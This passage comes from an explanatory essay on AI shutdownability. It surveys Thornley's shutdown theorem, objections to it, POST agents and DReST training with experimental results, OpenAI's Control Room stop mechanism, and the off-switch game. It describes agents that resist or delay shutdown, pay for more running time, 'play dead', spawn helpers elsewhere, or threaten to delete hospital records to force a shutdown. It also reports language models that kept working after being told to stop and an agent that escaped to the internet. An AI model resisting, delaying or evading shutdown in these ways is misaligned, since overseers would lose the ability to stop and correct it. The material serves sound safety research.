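The charge works because it makes the agent's reward for running negative. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result of this kind about AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows exactly how its environment works. AIμ treats death, which they define as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

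If all rewards are zero or more, and the agent has some option with a value above zero, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes the agent choose death instead of avoiding it. In standard models this kind of shift doesn't affect behavior, but it does here because the agent controls how many rewards it collects.

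Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that an agent that always wants to shut down is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. The charge avoids this problem by starting only after the shutdown order. Until then the agent earns 1 per step, so it has reason to work.

Martin and colleagues also prove that as AIXI learns about its environment and keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that it will die on its actual course falls toward zero, whatever the true chance is. This could weaken one remedy for deferral. A steady risk of breakage gave the wine's owner a reason to drink early, but only if she did not believe that the risk was shrinking too fast. An agent that had postponed its shutdown a thousand times without consequences might similarly learn that postponing was safe.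 AIXI is an idealised agent, so the theorem does not show that practical systems will learn this.

### Thornley's theorem

The agent with the charge obeys a shutdown order promptly, but it would rather not receive one, because it can expect 20 without an order and can get at most 0 once the order comes. Thornley's theorem concerns this incentive.

His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to press it. Suppose the button gets pressed with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 0.9 if the agent tries to press it. For the agent in the example, the three actions are worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it tries to prevent the press.

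The theorem does not require rewards or discounting. It applies to any agent that meets six conditions, which Thorstad sets out. In plain terms they are:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It likes a gamble better, or at least no less, when the gamble gives it a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
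4. Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It chooses by backward induction. It predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step after each action it could take now, and uses these predictions to evaluate the actions.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button. It cares only about what follows.

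If such an agent prefers some outcome it predicts if the button is not pressed to some outcome it predicts if the button is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If its preference runs the other way, it will reliably try to press the button. The theorem depends heavily on the sixth condition, because an agent with a strong dislike of tampering could leave the button alone even if it wanted to keep running. The theorem also does not apply to agents that have no preference about how long they run.

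### Predictions in a run with no last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, and an endless run has none.

Suppose an agent's only remaining task is to drink the EverBetter Wine, and that shutdown is worth 0. If the agent predicts that it will drink at step 99, continuing is worth 0.99, so it has reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it predicts that it will wait forever, continuing is worth 0, the same as shutdown, and the theorem doesn't determine what it will do. Neither prediction fits an agent that takes the better option at every step, because every plan for the wine fails the one-step deviation test. The theorem applies once the agent has definite predictions, but the fifth condition alone doesn't guarantee that accurate predictions are possible.

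Discounting fills this gap for the agent that earns 1 per step. If its later rewards stay between 0 and 1, rewards after the next T steps are worth at most 20 × 0.95ᵀ now. Predictions for the next 149 steps therefore determine the value of continuing to within 0.01, however the agent behaves afterwards. This property, continuity at infinity, also makes the one-step deviation test reliable.

Even in an endless run, the agent has a reason to disable the button now, because someone may press it in the meantime. Overseers therefore can't rely on the agent to keep putting off the job in the belief that a later version of itself will do it.

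### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad objects to the theorem without challenging backward induction, which some philosophers reject as a rule for choices over time. He argues that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. His example is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk because it prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference changes when it receives a request, and an artificial agent's might too.

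Thorstad gives two reasons why a shutdown request could matter. The first is that it carries information. Suppose, using figures that are not Thorstad's, that continuing to run is normally worth 20 to the agent, but −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe. The agent should stop if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. Suppose also that it starts at 0.1 percent and believes people are thirty times as likely to request a shutdown if a catastrophe is coming. Their request then raises its estimate to about 2.9 percent, and the agent stops. The off-switch game uses a similar idea.

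The other reason is that disabling the button after a request to shut down means defying that request. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences may be indifferent between pressing the button and disabling it when nobody has asked it to shut down. Once someone has asked, it is unlikely to be indifferent between honouring the request and disabling the button, so it would not meet the sixth condition.

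Thornley argues that it would be difficult to create agents that always do what people want, or to train an aversion to tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent that is far from perfectly obedient can still heed an emphatic warning not to cause a catastrophe. He notes that his dog is often disobedient but "will not eat me". Anyone who thinks AI agents would ignore such a warning needs to show that the agents will be badly confused about human preferences or hardly care about them.

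This is a good reply for agents that care about the people giving the order, but it deals less well with delay. The information in a shutdown request will stop the agent at once only if it makes the next step look dangerous. An agent that thinks the catastrophe is at least a hundred steps away can still gain by running one more step, and at the next step it may revise its estimate of the date. Respect for human preferences also leads to prompt shutdown only if the agent understands that people want it to stop now. Many shutdown orders will have nothing to do with catastrophe, and in those cases an agent may reasonably see little harm in finishing what it is doing.

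### Very patient agents in new situations

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) approach shutdown by assuming that an agent learns a reward function that leads to the best possible behaviour in every situation it encountered in training. Many reward functions do this, and they may differ in any way on situations the agent has never seen. Krakovna and Kramar also assume, roughly, that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

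They then place the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and others lead to unfamiliar states. At least one of these states is recurrent, meaning the agent can follow a plan that is sure to bring it back there. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best action can be changed by swapping the rewards for being shut down and for being in the recurrent state. In Thorstad's statement of the theorem, shutdown is no longer best under the new function if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

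Numbers make the role of patience clearer. Suppose that the learned function gives 2 per step for being shut down, and 1 per step for being in a recurrent state where the agent can stay for good. The recurrent state takes ten steps longer to reach, and the agent earns nothing on the way. Shutdown is clearly better. After the swap, shutdown gives 1 per step and the recurrent state gives 2, so the journey is worthwhile if

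2 × γ¹⁰ > 1,

which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.933. An agent with a factor of 0.9 still shuts down, and one with a factor of 0.95 does not.

Under the assumption, the agent is equally likely to have learned either function. Adding recurrent states creates more counterparts. With nine such states, each function that favours shutdown corresponds to nine that favour something else, provided the agent is patient enough. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that an agent is very likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations.

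Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose someone comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The three bad options do not make a decent person much less likely to walk away, because experience with other animals and other people's property carries over. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about albino ones. Current models generalise from related cases, though imperfectly, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in some situations is likely to honour them in similar ones.

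The objection refutes the claim that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely, but it leaves open what agents learn from the training they actually get. Thorstad accepts that their training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety. Those examples would also have to teach agents to shut down promptly. An agent that had mostly learned to complete its tasks might generalise from that experience and treat a shutdown order as another task to start after finishing the current one.

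Thorstad makes a similar point about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, including staying in operation. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, can count against staying on. Aaron Clark reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents with randomly selected desires, would not give better than even odds that such an agent chooses what promotes its survival. Clark replies that, whatever is true of goals in general, shutting an agent down early sets back any goal that takes time to achieve. The agent therefore has an incentive to continue, but Clark concedes that this is not enough to predict what it will do, because the strength of the incentive is unknown.

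### Orders with and without a date

If an agent is told to shut down but given no deadline, no log of its run can ever show that it disobeyed, because it could still shut down later. With a deadline of 60 steps, an agent that is still running at step 61 has disobeyed.

A shutdown order can be open-ended even if it appears to set a deadline. "Stop within 60 steps of finishing your task" sets no limit if the agent decides when the task is finished. "Stop as soon as it is safe" has the same weakness if the agent judges what is safe. The countdown has to start from something the agent does not control, such as the moment the overseer issues the order.

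Like the button, a date lets an agent rely on its later versions without deferring forever. A date alone does not give an agent a reason to comply if it does not want to stop, but its overseers will know when to give up on its cooperation and use other means.

### Definitions that allow a delay

Gunter and colleagues use a definition of shutdown that tolerates delay. They designate certain states as safe, and an agent that enters one cannot leave. An agent counts as safe if it reaches such a state, so it may resist for a while, or even improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. The designer can make the definition stricter by, for example, counting a state as safe only if the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment, or has shut down without creating copies or helpers elsewhere.

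One of the paper's theorems limits how much a small change in the agent's environment can delay shutdown. Suppose that every plan within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every plan within half that margin then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless the agent "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A change that creates such a state can produce an agent that never shuts down, even if the change is tiny.

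Requiring an agent to stop in fewer than N steps on average is stronger than requiring it to stop eventually. It implies that the agent is certain to stop eventually, and that its chance of running for 100N steps or more is below 1 percent. But it sets no deadline for any particular run, so an overseer watching an agent at step 50N cannot tell whether the run is long by chance or the agent has violated the requirement.

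Carey and Everitt (2023) define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. As Gunter and colleagues summarise it, the agent always shuts down when requested, ensures that it receives a shutdown command whenever not shutting down has negative expected utility, and never causes harm by shutting down. The first condition rules out temporary resistance. The second rules out keeping quiet about a problem to avoid a shutdown command. It may also require the agent to bring about its own shutdown command, which Thornley's version forbids.

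The condition that shutdown is never harmful is hard to meet. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and has deleted a batch from the first before writing it to the second. If it stops at once, the records are lost. "Finish safely, then stop" is a sensible instruction here, but it can delay shutdown because finishing safely can create more work. If each clean-up task leads to an average of 0.9 further tasks, ten tasks grow to an expected total of 100. If the average is one or more, the expected total has no limit, and the agent could keep cleaning up indefinitely even though every task is legitimate.

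The order therefore needs a limit that the agent cannot extend, such as "finish safely if you can, and stop within 60 steps in any case". As with any step limit, an overseer could defeat it by granting every reasonable request for more time. Even before an order arrives, the agent should not begin anything that it could neither complete nor undo within 60 steps. An agent that works this way comes close to meeting Carey and Everitt's third condition, because its overseers can stop it at any time with only a short, known delay.

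### Models and rules in current use

In some experiments, language models have kept working on a task after being told that the next step would shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), as Thorstad reports, found that this behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to the next task and letting the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models learned the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. These results suggest that much of the apparent resistance came from unclear orders. A test for deferral would have to measure how many steps a model runs after it has understood and agreed to an order.

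Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document about keeping people in control, meant to guide model development from 2027. To prevent deferral, such a code would have to specify how soon a model must stop after accepting an order to do so, and whether an unfinished task is a reason to wait.

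OpenAI limits the delay from outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache used in checking permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

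This requirement has a deadline and applies whether or not the agent agrees to it. The 35 seconds run from the overseers' decision, so the agent cannot postpone the limit by taking longer over its task. The system also changes what happens if nobody acts. The agent in the procrastination paradox could carry on without pressing the button, whereas a job under Control Room needs permission to continue. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until service returns.

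A hard stop of this kind can interrupt a job halfway through a delicate operation, a drawback that Carey and Everitt's third condition addresses. Because the stop acts on the model's output, programs that the agent had already started on other machines could also keep running. Gunter and colleagues' stricter definition would be useful here because it forbids helpers elsewhere.

The 35-second limit does not cover the time before someone decides to stop the job. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours. Under the present system, monitors can pause a job themselves if the risk looks serious enough, and otherwise they raise an alert. After an alert, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act, and that person may also see a reason to wait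 a little longer.

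## Agents that gain nothing by running longer

OpenAI's Control Room halts a job whether or not the agent would rather continue. A designer can also try to build an agent that has nothing to gain by continuing. The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one complete course of an agent's run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if:

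1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under POST, an agent that makes paperclips can prefer a two-step run that yields nine paperclips to one that yields five. But it has no preference between either of these and a three-step run, even if the three-step run yields seven thousand.

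### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

This agent can't be indifferent between runs of different lengths. If it were indifferent between the three-step run with seven paperclips and each of the two-step runs, it would consider all three equally good. It would then have to be indifferent between nine paperclips and five over two steps, and it isn't.

Indifference ends when one option improves slightly. Someone indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will take whichever comes with a free biscuit. But someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after some improvement or worsening of one option. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, and POST requires these gaps between runs of different lengths.

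An older proposal by Stuart Armstrong adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected value. Thornley objects that such an agent acts as if it were certain not to be shut down. It would make long-term investments that it will probably never see pay off, and it would have no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to shutdown commands.

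### Why the agent would not pay for more time

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different running times need not resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed running times. Whatever it does, it gives every possible running time some probability, since no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. So it always chooses between gambles over the same set of running times.

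Thornley compares such an agent to a customer in an ice cream shop where a spin of a wheel decides the flavour. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent that has no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. It applies when two options give positive probability to the same lengths. If one option is at least as good as the other given every length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses it. Thornley proves Neutrality from POST and other conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

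In one of Thornley's examples, people want to shut down the paperclip agent, which can either let them or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting.

| | Paperclips if the run lasts one step | Paperclips if it lasts two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists the shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time and allows it, because doing so yields one more paperclip in each column.

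The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have put toward its goals. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site.

Another exception arises when an agent can bind itself in advance. Suppose the agent is about to receive news, and can first build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. In one of Thornley's examples, building the robot raises the expected payoff of a three-step run from 2.5 to 3.33, because good news becomes more common among the runs that last three steps. The expected payoff of a two-step run doesn't change. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so uses no resources, although it would not resist shutdown after hearing the news.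 Thornley replies that building such robots will use some resources, and that a neutral agent will build one in the way that uses the fewest, without spending more to hide it.

Delay is harder to rule out than resistance, because an agent that agrees to stop and then runs one more step may lose nothing by doing so. Neutrality doesn't determine whether it takes that step. The definition of shutdown also matters. Thornley suggests defining it as receiving a signal telling the agent to shut itself down, so that a robot can still take care to avoid being hit by a car. But under this definition, two runs that receive the signal at step 100 have the same length even if one stops at step 101 and the other at step 10,000, so POST allows the agent to prefer the later stop.

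The designer could instead count length up to the moment the agent is actually off. If the agent loses nothing by stopping at any step, it chooses at random, which doesn't guarantee that it stops. For example, if its chance of stopping is 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, it has an even chance of running forever. A neutral agent therefore still needs a deadline that someone else enforces, but it won't give anything up to defeat the enforcement.

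### Training with DReST

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a way to train agents to satisfy POST.

1. The trainer puts the agent through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose earlier in the series.
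2. In each run, the trainer divides the agent's score, c, by the highest score possible for the length it chose, m.
3. The trainer multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks when the agent repeats a length:

reward = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, a perfect score earns 0.9 if it chooses the long one again and 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, if it chooses the short one. Alternating would be ideal, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and do as well as possible within the one it chooses. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy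 with the highest expected reward over more than one run does both.

Two measures track them:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

L is the length of the run, C is the score, and each sum covers all available lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of the achievable score that the agent obtains, given the length it chose.

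### Experiments in gridworlds

The first experiments used simple agents trained in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares where an agent collects coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on layouts not used in training. Each grid was at most five squares by five and had a button that delayed shutdown. In one example, the agent has two steps and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. A fully neutral and useful agent presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach.

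Cullen and colleagues used 976 gridworlds for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. They trained agents for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, using series of 32 runs and a λ of 0.9. For comparison, they trained other agents whose reward was only the value of the coins. The results below come from the October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents*.

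| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, coins only | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, coins only | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents trained on coins alone did better in the training gridworlds but worse in the new ones, and the revision suggests that choosing randomly helps prevent overfitting.

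### Tests on language models

The April version reported near-perfect neutrality for a language model. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the results, so they reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled the options. They trained four models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on 2,048 questions that asked when the model would be shut down and how well it would do a task. On new tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained on the task score alone. A perfectly random model would have scored about 0.90, because each question had only eight sampled answers. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

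A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to make early shutdown less likely, which their training had not covered. In one question, a model has a 65 percent chance of being shut down early, when its legal summary would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of being shut down later, when the summary would score 9. It can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 percent but lowers both scores by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, but a neutral agent would refuse. A follow-up test used questions where accepting the lower scores raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows the share of answers that accepted the lower scores.

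| Model | Main test, score only | Main test, DReST | Small gains, score only | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST did more than add noise, because noise alone would push these shares toward 50 percent, and two of them fell below it. But a fully neutral model would never pay for more time, and every model still paid in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test. Learning to choose randomly between lengths has therefore carried over only weakly to refusing to pay for more time. The models were also answering questions about described shutdowns, not acting as agents that could prolong their own runs.

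### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful than these scores suggest. He describes a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. One policy collects what it can in two steps, and the other presses the button and collects more. A conventional agent learns to press the button, while a fully neutral agent follows each policy half the time.

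Suppose the short run yields one coin and the long run yields a thousand. The neutral agent averages about 500 coins and the conventional agent gets 1,000. Both still have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long run yielded a million coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time. With ten equally likely lengths, it could miss almost nine tenths of the achievable total.

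Thorstad compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion. You will either go to jail or not, and either way you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly considers what would be best for each length of time it might run, and ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

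Cullen and colleagues concede that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reject that measure because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and agents with that preference may resist shutdown. Thornley also denies that the agent makes the tax evader's mistake. The evader would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. Even if the agent is rational, its users still get fewer coins.

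A better reply is that the agent need not choose at random once it is deployed. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, a neutral agent maximises expected utility as though it could not affect how long it will run. Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's account now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar yields $1 whether or not the agent reaches the next step. Investing yields nothing if it is shut down first and $3 if it is not. The agent adds up the yields for each option, gets 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing, and so invests.

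A neutral agent can still do badly because it ignores how its choices affect how long it runs. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly and have a 99 percent chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have only a 1 percent chance of running that long. The expected total is $100 for honesty and $3 for theft, but the neutral agent steals because theft yields a dollar more whether the run is short or long. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as bad. This remedy is acceptable if the first theft does little damage.

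Thorstad's objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that have to secure their own running time. It matters less if overseers decide how long an agent runs, because they can see that the long run is worth a thousand coins and leave the agent on.

### Runs that never end

Thornley counts "the shutdown signal is never received" as one possible length. A POST agent can therefore prefer one endless run to another, but it has no preference between an endless run and one that stops at step 10.

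If there are infinitely many possible lengths, the sum over them may have no finite value. Thornley's solution is to scale the utilities for different lengths carefully, which makes the agent act as if it gave each length a chosen probability. Suppose the designer gives each length 0.99 times the weight of the length before it. A reward at step t counts in every run that lasts at least t steps, so its total weight also falls by a factor of 0.99 per step. Under this geometric discounting, a POST agent with a bottle of EverBetter Wine would drink it at step 9 or 10.

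If the designer instead gives 99 percent of the weight to the run that never ends and spreads the remainder in the same way, waiting one more step is always better, so the agent never drinks the wine.

POST removes three of the four sources of deferral when the act is shutdown. A missing best date, a jump in value at infinity and a moving horizon can delay shutdown only if the agent prefers some stopping dates to others, and a POST agent doesn't. The fourth source, trust in a later self, remains because the agent loses nothing by leaving shutdown to its next version. For any other act, such as drinking the wine, all four sources remain because POST allows almost any preferences between runs of the same length.

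### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) go further and give the agent the goal of shutting itself down. According to the summary in *Towards shutdownable agents*, the agent does useful work as a means to that end. People therefore have to control the switch and use it only when the work is done, because otherwise the agent would shut itself down at once.

Such an agent has no reason to put off an order to stop, but it may rush its work. Suppose being shut down is worth 1 to the agent, and it discounts by 0.95 per step. Careful work takes 20 steps and always earns a shutdown, so it is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Rushed work takes five steps and earns a shutdown 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, the overseers make the agent start again and do the work carefully. Rushing is worth about 0.58, so the agent prefers it to careful work.

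The agent could do even better by frightening people into shutting it down. If threatening to delete a hospital's records had a 90 percent chance of getting the agent shut down one step later, the threat would be worth at least 0.86. Thornley's theorem predicts such attempts to cause a shutdown. The overseers could make threats unrewarding only by leaving the agent running when it is dangerous and they most need to shut it down.

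Without the discount, the agent would have no reason to hurry, but the procrastination paradox would return because each version of the agent could leave the work to the next.

Discounting makes the earliest possible shutdown the best option and very late ones worth almost nothing, so a best option exists and the value no longer jumps at infinity. The agent also loses value by leaving the work to a later self. A moving horizon can still cause trouble. If the agent looks only four steps ahead and the work takes 20, it sees no benefit in starting, though it would still see the benefit of a threat that works within those four steps.

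### Obedience ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid both delay and haste by ranking what the agent values. In a game with a single round, an assistant can carry out an action at once and disable the off switch, wait for a person to approve the action or turn the assistant off, or turn itself off. It has five utilities, in descending order of weight:

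1. Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or turning itself off.
2. Access to the switch falls if the assistant changes the expected chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution falls if an action changes how well the assistant could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task utility lies between −B and B.

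The assistant maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The theorem also requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the scale of the caution penalty. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It pursues the task only within those limits.

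For example, let B be 10 and c be 0.5. The weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet all the conditions. By waiting instead of acting, the assistant gains 2 × 73 = 146 in deference. By acting, it could gain at most 84 in truthfulness, 41 in caution and 20 in the task, or 145 in total. So no task within the bounds is valuable enough to make it bypass the person. The bounds are essential because a reward that keeps doubling, like Casper's reservoir, would eventually outweigh any fixed set of weights.

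The first utility also penalises an assistant that turns itself off without being asked, so, unlike Goldstein and Robinson's agent, it has no reason to seek shutdown.

The theorem assumes that the assistant has exactly these utilities and maximises them perfectly. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the assistant has learned them with small errors, and extends the guarantee to discounted, multi-step runs in which the agent may create successors. No general procedure can determine whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever break the safety requirements, but an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps. This gives overseers another reason to set requirements with fixed dates.

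In the one-round game, an "off" reply takes effect immediately, so the assistant can't agree to stop and then keep running. To cover such delays, a designer would have to count every late step as a breach of deference, like the penalty per late step in the earlier shutdown example. The immediate penalty would outweigh any bounded task gain from the next step. The agent would then not delay because a later date is always better, because the payoff jumps at infinity, or because its horizon keeps moving. It also would not leave the shutdown to a later self, since waiting would itself be a breach.

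The ranking does not help the agent decide when to do anything else. An assistant that had to choose when to open the EverBetter Wine would still have no best step at which to open it. It would also wait for a person's approval first, and Nayebi assumes in the game that the person always replies.

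## Agents that keep asking instead of acting

An assistant that ranks obedience above its task waits for approval because its designer rewards waiting. The task itself can also give an agent a reason to wait. If its task is to do what a person wants but it is unsure what that is, asking may prevent a mistake, but the same reason can keep it asking long after it should have acted.

### The off-switch game

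*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which. (The numbers are an illustration.) Acting at once is worth

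0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational person to decide than by taking its other options, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, if a good action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −10, a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good still expects slightly more from waiting (9.9) than from acting (9.8).

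Waiting helps the robot because the person's choice depends on how good the action is. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

### One more question

The off-switch game ends after one answer, so the robot can't keep asking forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer interactions to future work, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still lists a repeated version as a next step.

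Suppose the person is unsure too. Each of her answers is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the robot can ask any number of times before it decides. The table shows how the value of its decision depends on the number of questions, if the robot fixes that number in advance.

| Questions | Value if asking is free | Value if each question costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
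| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 4.36 |
| 4 | 5.11 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 5.42 | 4.42 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 4.30 |
| 7 | 5.67 | 4.27 |

When asking is free, the value keeps rising toward 6 but never reaches it, while asking forever is worth 0. The robot is in the same position as the owner of the EverBetter Wine. Its reasoning at each step agrees with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains that, under this theorem, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. The theorem compares deciding now with deciding after learning more, so it doesn't cover an agent that never decides.

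When each question lowers the robot's payoff by 0.2, the best fixed number of questions is five. The robot can do better by deciding after each answer whether to ask another. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "no" divides them by 4, so only the difference between the number of "yes" and "no" answers matters. The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One more "yes" than "no" raises the probability that the action is good to 86 percent, and two more raise it to 96 percent.

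The best rule is to act once "yes" leads by two and to drop the idea once "no" leads by three. When "yes" leads by two, acting is worth 9.2, while asking again and then continuing as well as possible is worth about 9.14. The robot asks 3.7 questions on average, and the rule is worth 4.92 after subtracting the penalty for each question. As the penalty per question falls toward zero, the lead the robot needs before acting grows without limit. If the penalty is above 2, the robot acts without asking.

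With a short horizon, this robot acts too soon. If it looks only one question ahead, it acts once "yes" leads by one, because it would still act even if a single "no" brought it back to 60 percent. Its plan is then worth only 4.42.

A loss of 0.2 for each step of delay has the same effect if every question takes one step. But if the designer penalizes only questions, the robot can wait in silence without penalty, so the designer should also penalize the time it spends undecided.

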